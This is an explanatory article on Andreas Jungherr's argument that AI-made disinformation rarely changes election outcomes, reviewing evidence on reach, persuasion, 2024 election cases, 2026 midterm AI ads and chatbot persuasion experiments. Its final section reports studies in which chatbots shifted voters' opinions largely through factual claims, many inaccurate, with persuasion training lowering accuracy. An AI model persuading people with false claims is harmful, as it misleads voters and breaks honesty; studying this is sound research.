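# Andreas Jungherr's skepticism about alarm over AI-driven election manipulation

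## What Jungherr has said about AI and elections

Andreas Jungherr is a political scientist at the University of Bamberg in Germany who studies how digital technology affects politics. Around 2024, a year of national elections in the United States, India, Britain, Mexico, Indonesia and Taiwan, he argued in talks, interviews and papers that fakes made with AI were unlikely to decide elections, and that exaggerated warnings about them could themselves damage democracy. Other researchers doubt that anyone can be so sure, because the effects of false content may build up over years and the platforms hold the data that would settle the question.

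Jungherr holds Bamberg's chair of political science with a focus on digital transformation. He began experimenting with analyses of Twitter for his master's thesis at the end of the 2000s, according to bidt's *Portrait* of him, and digital election campaigns have been one of his subjects ever since. (bidt is the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, whose board he joined in May 2025.)

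### Terms

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent, and disinformation is the kind that someone spreads deliberately. Philipp Müller, a communication scholar at the University of Mannheim, used narrower definitions at Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *Desinformation vor der Europawahl 2024* (2024), where he and Jungherr were both panelists. In his view, a statement counts as either one only if somebody could prove it false. Much of what circulates on partisan websites does not meet that condition because it is rumour, slander or conspiracy stories with no single claim to check. Calling something disinformation also means assuming that the source knew it was false, which is hard to show.

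Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or audio recording that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not.

Jungherr's case also depends on distinguishing reach from persuasive effect. Reach is how many people see a piece of content and how much of what they see it makes up. Persuasive effect is the change in attitude or vote that the content causes in those who see it. News reports often confuse the two. The moderator of the 2024 briefing gave the example of a story reporting that Facebook had shown certain advertisements 200 million times. That figure doesn't measure how many people looked at the advertisements or whether any of them voted differently as a result.

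### The alarm of 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year worry about AI and elections was widespread. In a November 2023 poll, 58% of US adults were concerned that AI could increase the spread of false information in the coming presidential election (Henshall, *Tech Companies Are Taking Action on AI Election Misinformation. Will It Matter?*, TIME, 2023). In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, and warned that their spread could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments. Müller later recalled a press uproar in 2023 about generative AI bringing the end of truth.

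Specialists' claims were often more measured than the headlines. Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, told Henshall that a single piece of AI-generated misinformation had very little chance of swaying an election. She expected a different harm in the 2024 cycle. Because everyone knew that deepfakes existed, people could dismiss real evidence as fake and lose trust in important sources. She thought highly personalised targeting and very persuasive AI agents might eventually combine to make mass persuasion possible. Jungherr's arguments bear most directly on the cruder fear that voters would believe fakes and change their votes, and are a weaker reply to Seger's concerns.

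### From 2021 to the European election

Jungherr's skepticism predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Jungherr, then at the University of Jena, and Ralph Schroeder of the University of Oxford published *Disinformation and the Structural Transformations of the Public Arena*. They examined fears about disinformation, filter bubbles and bots. They called disinformation "a limited problem with limited reach among the public" and described public concern about it as a moral panic, meaning a fear out of proportion to the evidence. They wanted researchers and regulators to look instead at the economic pressure on news organisations, the hollowing out of political parties, and how newspapers and broadcasters now share the power to direct public attention with digital platforms.

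Jungherr brought AI into his argument in a talk on 26 April 2023, *Wirkpotenzial und Reichweite von digitaler Desinformation* ("Potential effects and reach of digital disinformation"). He thought disinformation was generally unlikely to persuade people and that radicalisation was a problem of particular groups, not of society as a whole. He took more seriously the loss of trust in media and institutions, which he thought warnings about disinformation might help cause.

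Jungherr's slide on AI lists two risks and two benefits. AI gives interested parties more ways to produce and spread falsehoods, and it also generates plausible but false statements because of how it works. But it helps platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube find and block false content. Jungherr also expected it to increase demand for institutions that vouch for information, which would give news brands a chance to stand out by checking what they publish. In April 2023 there was little evidence to test that forecast against.

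The advice that followed was "Don't panic!", in English, on a slide of its own. The next slide is less breezy. Societies can cope with disinformation, Jungherr told his audience, as long as several conditions hold:

- The media, between them, can put false claims in context and refute them.
- Political elites feel bound to a shared set of facts and do not accustom their followers to falsehoods for short-term gain.
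- Present fears do not carry societies away into overly restrictive regulation.
- The public becomes more competent with digital media, and so do academics, journalists and politicians.

The second condition is demanding, and Jungherr doubts that American politics meets it. He also complained in the talk that researchers, funders and governments showed surprisingly little interest in measuring how much disinformation there was, especially in the European Union. If nobody had measured the problem in Europe, the case for calling it small is also weaker, because the evidence for it was mostly American.

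In Müller-Brehm's *Welche Fragen bleiben, wenn der Hype abebbt?*, a German interview from the months after ChatGPT's launch, Jungherr said that the fear of manipulation is itself politically dangerous. If people assume that voters decide on the basis of manipulated information, the losers of an election have many reasons to call it illegitimate. He called this extremely dangerous and saw it happening in the United States and, with certain actors, in Germany. He also worried that if chatbots answer people's questions directly, fewer people will visit the sources, small and medium-sized news sites will lose income, and over time there will be fewer places to get political information.

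By November 2023, Meta had said it would require labels on political advertisements that had been digitally altered in misleading ways, and Microsoft had offered tools to watermark AI-generated content. Jungherr told Henshall that watermarks would probably not work, because malicious actors could use openly published models such as Meta's Llama 2. He saw the measures as "an attempt by these companies to avoid negative coverage".

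Jungherr said that studies consistently find that misinformation has not measurably changed the outcome of previous US elections. He thought people overestimate its effects because they overestimate how easily voters change their minds on charged issues and how capable technologies like AI are. He acknowledged that scholars in media studies and psychology tend to give these effects more credence than political scientists do. However, a shift too small for a study to detect could still decide a close race, and findings about earlier elections can't by themselves show what a new technology will do in the next one.

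Jungherr gave his firmest verdicts at a briefing on 4 June 2024, five days before Germans voted for the European Parliament. It was held by Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert assessments. When the moderator asked about generative AI, Jungherr began by acknowledging that it makes content cheaper to produce. He saw two risks in this. First, people who had lacked the money or skill to forge pictures could now make striking material for their own circles, which might mobilise a group whether or not its members believed it. Second, in the first hours after an attack or accident, many people are searching and little reliable information exists, so someone who wants to disrupt the discussion can fill the gap with generated material that search engines rank as relevant. Jungherr credited the American researcher danah boyd with the term for such gaps, "data voids".

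He doubted, however, that people would seek this material out or find it convincing, or that established journalism would be unable to put it in context. He concluded that generative AI was a tool that would play a part in communication generally, but he did not believe it was a "Game Changer" in this case (he used the English words).

The moderator closed by asking whether, on balance, disinformation would leave the European election unaffected. Jungherr replied that "digital disinformation will not influence the European election" (translated). He added the word "digital" himself. He was "not quite so relaxed" about Russia's suspected or proven ties to Europe's right-wing populists.

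This was an unqualified forecast in a field where such forecasts are hard to support. Müller had opened the same briefing by saying that nobody could tell with certainty whether disinformation campaigns shift a result by one or two percentage points. He too expected no sudden campaign to overturn the polls in the last days. But he added that false content had been flowing into public debate for years, and that measuring its total effect would require rerunning the past decade without it. Earlier in the hour, Jungherr had responded to this sort of caution by saying that one should still look at the existing studies and ask which way they lean. His forecast is best read as a judgement of that kind about one election, and it does not address what ten years of such content may have done.

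Jungherr said that Russia and China clearly influence democratic systems, and that democracies had been naive about this for twenty or thirty years, sometimes knowingly. But he said only a fraction of this influence is visible online. He mentioned China's many human agents in Taiwan and Austrian members of parliament with personal ties to Russia, and urged journalists to investigate such connections more energetically.

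Jungherr thought some countries were more vulnerable to disinformation than others, depending on whether their politicians and media hoped to gain from spreading it. He cited the United States as a vulnerable country. Republican politicians there, he said, had been willing for ten or twenty years to use false claims for tactical advantage, and commercial media had learned that such claims bring clicks. The calm forecast for the European election therefore does not automatically apply to an American one.

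In July 2024, he published an article on the regulation of disinformation. His chair announced it in the University of Bamberg's *Neueste Publikationen*, asking what "we need to know before we boldly venture forth" and solve the problem.

### After the elections of 2024

Jungherr returned to the subject at a second briefing, Science Media Center Germany's *Wirkung sozialer Medien im Wahlkampf* ("The effect of social media in election campaigns"). The transcript is dated 8 January 2024, but the year must be a mistake for 2025. The speakers discuss an early German election a little more than six weeks away and Mark Zuckerberg's announcement, the day before, that Meta would drop its fact-checkers in the United States. Both events took place in early 2025, so Jungherr was speaking after the big election year of 2024.

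Jungherr said most people automatically expect AI in campaigns to bring masses of unreliable content, forgeries and personal attacks. He did not expect that "for now". He thought the early election date had caught the German parties before they could learn from the American campaign, so their own would look more conventional than people had assumed. He expected them to experiment behind the scenes with cheaper content, material in several languages, and chatbots that explain a party's programme, and he encouraged this. People had earlier worried enormously about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that claimed to target voters by personality type, and then about disinformation. In his view, hindsight showed that these dangers were never as large as editorials had made them look.

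The hard case for Jungherr's skepticism was Romania, where a little-noticed candidate had come first in a round of the presidential election in late 2024 after a strong campaign on TikTok. Jungherr responded tentatively. He said few of the people commenting were experts on Romania, and he did not claim to be one. He wondered whether mobile coverage in the countryside was good enough for people to be on TikTok all the time. If he suspected foreign influence or a surprise campaign effect, he said, he would first look at who had been active locally, which organisations had been there and who had paid for advertising. He acknowledged that his picture of the situation might be a caricature.

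He was suggesting where to look for an explanation, and offered no evidence that it lay there. Von Sikorski and Hameleers read the case very differently. In *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they call it a particularly stark example of disinformation campaigns disrupting the democratic process, and point to thousands of fake social media accounts.

At the same briefing, Jungherr warned against taking his own argument too far. He said that nobody wins an election through an effective TikTok or Facebook campaign, but that Germans in particular tend to conclude, wrongly, that digital media are trivial and can be ignored. He said digital media have changed how politicians campaign and how people follow politics. Because nearly all parties use them, the advantages partly cancel out and have little visible effect on the result.

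Jungherr's position did not change through 2025, but his tone grew sharper. In March, he shared an interview on Bluesky in which he had explained why he considered fears of digital disinformation exaggerated. In June, he announced *Political Disinformation*, a preprint reviewing the research, in which he describes advances in AI as the latest addition to anxieties that go back to the populist victories of 2016. On 8 July, he praised an essay by the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay as an "excellent corrective" to the alarmist stories of "AI-panic merchants".

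He explained his standard most clearly to bidt later that year, saying that disinformation is dangerous when it convinces large numbers of people of things that are untrue and against their own interests as they understand them. He knew of little empirical evidence that it can do this. A false message that kept a few thousand supporters at home in a close race would not meet this high standard, but it could change who governs. Judith Möller, a communication researcher at the University of Hamburg, had made the related point at the January briefing that media effects are small but some elections are decided by small margins.

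His research on AI has broadened. In one bidt project, he is studying how parties learn to use generative AI in their campaigns. In another, led by Florian Töpfl of the University of Passau, researchers are examining whether language models from authoritarian states reproduce those states' propaganda, and where in the system the influence enters.

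## Why he expects false content to change few votes

For a fake to swing an election by persuasion, it has to reach voters who could still change their minds, they have to believe it, and the effect has to last until they vote. Jungherr doesn't formally set out these steps, but most of what he says about disinformation concerns one of them. He thinks most people drop out at each step.

An invented example, not Jungherr's, shows how a widely seen fake video could change few votes. Suppose the video appears in a country with 10 million voters, and 5% of them see it. Of those viewers, 10% are open to changing their vote, 10% of that group believe the video, and 20% of the believers still act on it on election day. The video would then reach half a million people but change 1,000 votes, or 0.01% of the electorate. That could still be enough to decide a very close election. In 2000, George W.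 Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes.

### How many people see it

In his April 2023 talk, Jungherr relied mainly on one new study for his argument about reach. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, tracked the web browsing of 1,151 American adults for the four weeks before the election and the week after it. They checked about 7.5 million visits against a list of 1,796 sites known for repeatedly publishing false information, and found that 26.2% of Americans had visited at least one of them. An earlier team had used the same approach in 2016 and found 44.3%, even though its list had only 490 sites. Those who visited such sites in 2020 made about 23 visits on average and stayed about 39 seconds each time, or roughly fifteen minutes in total over five weeks.

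Moore and colleagues extrapolated that the quarter of adults who visited untrustworthy sites in 2020 came to nearly 68 million Americans, who made 1.5 billion visits. They warned readers not to conclude that misinformation had become less of a problem. The decline was also uneven, since 85% of people with the most conservative news diets had visited an untrustworthy site in 2016 and the share was not significantly lower in 2020.

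The overall share of people who visit untrustworthy websites has kept falling. Ross Dahlke presented figures for 2024 at a conference in June 2026, and Bruns (2026) reports in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* that the share was down to about 16%. However, according to the preprint *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, the people who still visited these sites did so more often than before.

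One visit doesn't show how much of a person's information comes from such sites. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, tried to measure this with data on what a representative sample of Americans viewed on television, computers and phones. Jungherr quoted their results from memory at Science Media Center Germany's June 2024 briefing, saying that news makes up 14% of the average American's media diet and false information only 1%.

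The first figure is right, since Allen and colleagues put news at 14.2% of media use at most. They put fake news at 0.15% of all media use, so Jungherr's second figure, 1%, is correct only as a share of news (1% of 14.2% is about 0.14%). Someone who spends eight hours a day with media would see at most 68 minutes of news and about 43 seconds of fake news. A journalist who took the 1% as a share of all media use would have overstated the amount of fake news almost sevenfold, so the loose wording made Jungherr's case look weaker than it was.

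Philipp Müller said at the same briefing that in all the German tracking studies he knew of, fewer than 10% of participants visited a disinformation website even once over perhaps 30 days. But he said he knew of no study showing how many people regularly see false content while scrolling through a feed.

The biggest weakness in the evidence on reach is that browser data record only the pages people open. They don't show when someone scrolls past a false headline on Facebook or watches a doctored clip in the TikTok app. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that part of the decline since 2016 may be a move from websites to feeds and apps. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a 2020 review of the research, treats such counts as a lower bound for similar reasons. The gap is a particular problem for an argument about AI, because a deepfake is more likely to spread as a clip in a feed than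 as an article on a website.

Private messaging apps are even harder to study. In the Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?*, the misinformation researcher Sacha Altay argues that the pattern there is probably the same. He sees no reason why his mother, who trusts mainstream news, would suddenly look for unofficial channels on Telegram. That is plausible, but he infers it from how people usually behave, and nobody has measured it.

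### Whether it changes their vote

In 2023, Jungherr gave several reasons for thinking persuasion unlikely. A message must overcome people's existing attitudes. When it does have an effect, the effect usually fades, because people forget the message or because their friends and usual news sources bring them back to their earlier views. Most people who come across disinformation also already hold the view it supports. In June 2024, he said that researchers have been trying for thirty years to alert the public to the dangers of climate change, and that their experience shows citizens are "relatively information-resilient" (translated).

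The best evidence that campaign messages have little effect comes from field experiments, in which researchers send a message to randomly chosen voters and compare them with the rest. In 2018 the American political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 such experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero. They did find effects in rare cases, for instance when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but these effects later decayed. This closely fits Jungherr's claim about fading. However, the experiments tested ordinary campaign material, not something like a convincing fake of a candidate taking a bribe. No ethics board would let researchers test such a fake on real voters in the last week of a campaign.

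A second kind of evidence comes from a real disinformation campaign. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their timelines. Henshall's 2023 TIME article cited their paper, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, alongside Jungherr's comments. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran accounts impersonating Americans, and the researchers estimated that its posts could have reached at least 32 million US Twitter users.

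The same data make that number much less alarming. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly went to people likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

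This is good evidence against a large effect. It can't rule out a small one, since the study was observational, covered one platform and counted posts that appeared in a timeline whether or not anyone read them. The researchers also point out that a campaign can work without converting anyone, by getting its own side to turn out or the other side to stay at home. Viewers' existing agreement is a good reason to doubt that the posts convert them, but not that the posts mobilise them.

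Jungherr's slide cites Moore and colleagues for the claim that viewers already agree with what they see, but this is partly an inference. The researchers recorded which candidate people supported and which sites they visited, and found that 36.2% of Trump supporters and 17.8% of Biden supporters had visited an untrustworthy site. The audience was partisan, though it included Biden supporters too. The study doesn't show what visitors believed about any particular claim before they read it.

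*Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs* (Dahlke and Hancock, 2025), a later study of the same election, followed 1,194 Americans through two survey waves. It found that people who had visited untrustworthy websites were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won. This is an association, and people who already distrusted the election may have sought out such sites. A belief about who won also comes too late to change a vote in that election. But Jungherr himself worries about whether losers accept defeat, and a test that looks only at vote choice would miss any effect on that.

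### When politicians and journalists pass it on

Jungherr makes one large exception to his skepticism. He said in 2023 that disinformation usually becomes dangerous when political elites or mass media take it up, because they give it a larger audience and more credibility. In the invented example, suppose a party leader repeats the fake and the evening news covers it, so that half the electorate sees it and 20% of the open-minded viewers believe it. The number of changed votes would rise from 1,000 to 20,000.

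In Germany, a post on X gets a large audience only if other media repeat it. Hamburg media researcher Judith Möller said at Science Media Center Germany's January 2025 briefing that only 9% of people in a 2024 survey used X, and about 5% used it for news. Jungherr blames commercial media in the United States for picking up "big if true" stories, and for giving Trump constant coverage in his first primary campaign because he brought ratings and clicks.

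Republican politicians in the US have also become more willing to pass on bad sources. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that the proportion of their links leading to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022. Among Democrats it stayed below 1%.

Jungherr's other example was a 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who had data on which vaccine stories American Facebook users saw. As Jungherr described it, vaccine skepticism from normal journalism was far more visible than material from false-news sources. The researchers estimated that skeptical content without a fact-checker's warning reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated 46 times as much as content that fact-checkers had flagged. The flagged content was more persuasive per view, but few people saw it. Much of the effect came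 from accurate stories about rare deaths after vaccination, whose headlines left a misleading impression.

This strongly supports Jungherr's argument about reach. It fits less well with his view that people are hard to persuade, because it implies that misleading content can shift intentions on a large scale once enough people see it. It also means that most of the studies above, which measure only false content, leave out material that may matter more.

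Jungherr argues in a slide that when elites and media amplify a falsehood, the cause is their behaviour, not the disinformation. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, and it shows reformers where to look. It is less helpful for predicting election results, because voters still see a fake when a party leader reposts one from an anonymous account. *Citizens Versus the Internet* cites research showing that fake news and partisan outlets such as Fox News influenced each other's agendas from 2014 to 2016, which suggests the two are hard to separate in practice. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that false content rarely has much effect without help from powerful people, and that the amount of help varies by country.

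### What generative AI changes

The risks that Jungherr sees in generative AI come mostly from cheaper production of false content. Making a thousand fakes instead of ten doesn't get a campaign more attention from voters or give it more undecided voters to persuade. In the example, if cheaper production doubled the number of people who saw the fake, the number of changed votes would rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in Henshall's article, saying that misleading content was already easy for anyone to produce.

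Website figures from 2024 so far also support this expectation. AI-generated untrustworthy sites reached more people than in 2020 but remained a small fraction of total exposure to untrustworthy sites. Müller told the June 2024 briefing that the first experiments had found little difference in belief between people shown a deepfake video and people given the same false claim as text. He added that outside the laboratory, video may catch the eye of someone scrolling through a feed when text would not. Jungherr needs to account for this possibility, because it would mean that AI affects reach as well as supply.

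Two of the risks he conceded also fall outside the persuasion chain. Generated images may mobilise a group to vote in larger numbers, whether or not its members believe the images. The other risk, that fakes can fill a gap in reliable information during breaking news, depends mostly on timing. His point about fading applies much less to a fake that appears the night before a vote, when people have little time to forget it and reporters have little time to check it. If every believer in the example still acted on the fake, it would change 5,000 votes instead of 1,000.

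His 2023 and 2024 arguments hardly cover chatbots that argue with voters directly, another kind of AI influence that researchers have since tested in experiments.

### Cumulative effects, missing data and close races

The chain follows one fake through one campaign, and Müller's main objection is that disinformation may not work that way. In June 2024 he described a permanent background noise of false content that had gone on for almost a decade and was gradually changing what people consider acceptable to say. He thought Russia mainly wanted to wear down trust in democracy over the long term, partly by supporting right-wing populists in the countries concerned. He said nobody could responsibly put a number on the effect, but he personally guessed that the far-right party AfD would poll a few percentage points lower without it.

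In January 2025 Jungherr said the effect of repeated exposure is hard to study because it is much easier to show participants a single post and measure their reaction than to reproduce months of seeing hundreds of posts a day that lean the same way. He said a single post affects a thousand people in a thousand different ways, but a constant stream may push them in a more uniform direction.

Jungherr partly conceded this point at that briefing, saying that the direct effect of any media content is rather small "if we are not dealing with cumulative effects" (translated), which is the condition Müller was questioning. His broader reply is that the causes lie in established parties' failure to find convincing answers to problems voters care about, which creates openings for provocative outsiders. He sees false stories as a symptom that spreads because people are already angry. This may well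 be right, but it doesn't refute Müller's account, because discontent could make people receptive to false stories, and years of such stories could deepen the discontent. Neither man has data that separate the two effects, and Müller's figure of a few percentage points is no better supported than Jungherr's confidence that false content changes few votes.

The platforms hold much of the data that would help. Möller said in January 2025 that the EU's Digital Services Act should give researchers better access, but that the early German election had come too soon for them to use it. The data that platforms do share can also be faulty. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) mention an error in data that Facebook gave to selected research teams, and think it probably led earlier studies to overestimate how common false information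 was on the platform. Jungherr's advice to ask which way the existing studies point is sensible when the gaps are random. It is less reassuring if feeds and private messages differ systematically from websites, because further studies of websites would share the same bias.

Close races pose a simpler problem for his argument. In January 2025 he said that the effects of digital media are real but don't necessarily show up as an extra five percent for one party. A much smaller shift can decide a close race, and studies of a thousand or so people are unlikely to detect it.

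Some researchers disagree with the skeptics. In a 2024 comment in *Nature*, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than people might think, and that efforts to fight it are justified and urgent. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Jungherr's case is strongest on whether a false story changes someone's vote. Ecker and colleagues are also concerned with false beliefs that persist after the evidence has settled the matter, such as the belief that widespread fraud decided the 2020 US election. Such beliefs could be widespread even if false stories change very few votes.

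In a footnote, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch restrict this argument to Western democracies. They expect digital disinformation to carry greater risk in countries with weak media institutions, such as Myanmar and the Philippines, in those facing long-term foreign influence operations, such as Taiwan, and in those at war, such as Ukraine. Romania is hard to classify because it is an EU member, but officials suspected Russian interference in its 2024 presidential election.

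## What elections and persuasion experiments since 2023 show

Jungherr's forecast that digital disinformation would not influence the European election of June 2024 has held up, as far as anyone has checked. Simon and Altay report in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that Britain's Alan Turing Institute confirmed 11 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the European and French elections combined, and 16 in the British general election. The institute saw no evidence that they had meaningfully affected any result. But it counted only material made with AI, while Jungherr's forecast covered all digital disinformation.

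### Counts of AI content in 2024

Simon and Altay's essay, which Jungherr praised when it came out, collects similar counts from elections around the world.

| Material | Share that involved AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during election periods | under 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |
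| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh (deepfakes only) | 1.9% |
| US election misinformation in the News Literacy Project's collection | about 6% |

Most of these figures are shares of what fact-checkers chose to examine, and none of them measures an effect on votes. Such shares omit fakes that nobody recognised as AI, and they count a clip with ten million viewers the same as one with a thousand. The Indian figure is the most useful because the researchers started from about two million WhatsApp messages, and private messaging is usually the hardest place for researchers to observe.

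Simon and Altay argue that if AI content had swayed many voters, it would have left traces even in poor data, such as gaps between polls and results. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. That seems right for 2024. However, they also report that most American campaign teams used AI only for routine tasks such as drafting emails, so the year was a weak test of the effects of heavy use by campaigns.

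In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They judged that in 39 of the 78 cases, the makers did not intend to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out what he typed. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 cases of political deception worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised by how few cases there were, but acknowledge that the database may be missing many. A German Marshall Fund list covering a somewhat longer period has 133 entries.

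They also estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, using an actor or a Photoshop expert, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. This is a good response to fears of one spectacular fake but a weaker one to fears about volume, since a thousand different fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000. They reply, as Jungherr does, that extra supply competes for the same viewers.

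### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Critics of the skeptics usually point to particular elections. In Slovakia, an AI-made recording in which a pro-European party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote spread widely two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. His party lost to that of Robert Fico, who was friendlier to Russia. Jungherr's point that the effects of persuasion fade doesn't help him much here, because they had so little time to fade before the vote. But nobody measured how many votes the clip changed. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia probably explain both why the clip spread and why Fico won. Their explanation is plausible, but it hasn't been measured any more than the claim that the fake decided the election.

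In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant who had hired him $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and they doubt that many people would believe the president was phoning them personally to ask them to stay at home. There is no known measured effect on turnout.

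Romania is the most serious case because its Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had taken seriously, won the first round in November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. The court ruled less than two weeks later, after the president had released intelligence files describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu. The judges cited undeclared campaign financing and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. But the files mostly describe networks of accounts and paid influencers, and deepfakes played little part in the case. Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign won.

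Romania is relevant even though the case involved little AI, because Jungherr's skepticism covers digital disinformation in general. He also argues that false content reaches a large audience mainly through established politicians and mass media. If coordinated accounts did put an obscure candidate into millions of TikTok feeds, they did so largely without help from either.

### The 2026 midterms

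American campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising in 2024. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers one possible explanation. It reports that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because they want to limit legal and reputational damage. If campaigns held back for the same reason, their restraint will last only as long as they expect such damage from abandoning it.

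By the midterm elections of November 2026 many of them had dropped it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its first list for the new cycle had 33 ads in May 2026, and the count reached at least 164 by early September. By 11 October the list had 220 ads, and spending on them had reached $137 million, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Spending finally reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and Republican-affiliated groups sponsored 90% of the ads, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

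Disclosure became less common as the number of AI ads grew. In May, 48% of the ads carried a disclaimer about AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By October, fewer than 30% did. All of these figures are probably too low, because the federal government and many states don't require labels, so the researchers have to find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own tracking of AI visuals.

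The $187 million also doesn't measure deception, because some of the ads used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a handshake. Others were deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. AI makes ads cheap to produce, but the $187 million that campaigns paid to show them to people shows that reach is still expensive, as the skeptics would have predicted.

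Talarico won. In NPR's post-mortem, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The results alone can't establish that the ads didn't sway voters, because Talarico might have won by more if nobody had faked him. Researchers would have to compare voters who saw the ads with similar voters who didn't. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg before the election that viewers may recognise an ad as AI-made and still be influenced by its false claims. But the side that did most of the spending lost badly, so a very large effect seems unlikely.

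A major party's candidate released the Texas ad himself, so it falls under the exception Jungherr makes for powerful politicians and is not a clean test of his argument.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a large set of experiments on this kind of persuasion. These experiments are the best evidence so far against Jungherr's view that political opinions hardly change.

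The *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments in which people talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly filed their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part before their countries' 2025 elections.

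According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a roughly six-minute conversation in the American experiment shifted support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and was especially effective at getting Trump supporters to view Kamala Harris more favourably. In Canada and Poland, the shift among the other side's voters was about ten points. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where few people had a party line to follow, support among skeptics rose by nearly 15 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

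Points on such a scale are not percentages of the vote. A Trump supporter who rates Harris at 24 out of 100 instead of 20 will still vote for Trump. Two thirds of the effect had also faded after a month, which partly supports Jungherr. But the remaining third is still more than his account suggests, and a campaign could hold its conversations in the final week before the election.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 percentage points. One told to offer plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11, as Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's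 effect by as much as 51%. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less, although Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points.

Both papers found that the chatbots persuade largely by making factual claims, many of them wrong. When Lin's team stopped its chatbots from using facts and evidence, their effect fell by more than half. The *Science* team checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods which made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from about 80% to 60% when researchers told it to present facts. In the *Nature* experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing positions made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. A few months earlier, Simon and Altay had hoped that chatbots would persuade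 best when the evidence was on their side. These results weaken that hope, because a chatbot can produce plausible claims faster than anyone can check them.

Two follow-ups in 2026 addressed obvious doubts. One doubt is that participants may report a new opinion but not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this on 14,779 adults in Britain and found that chatbots could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses.

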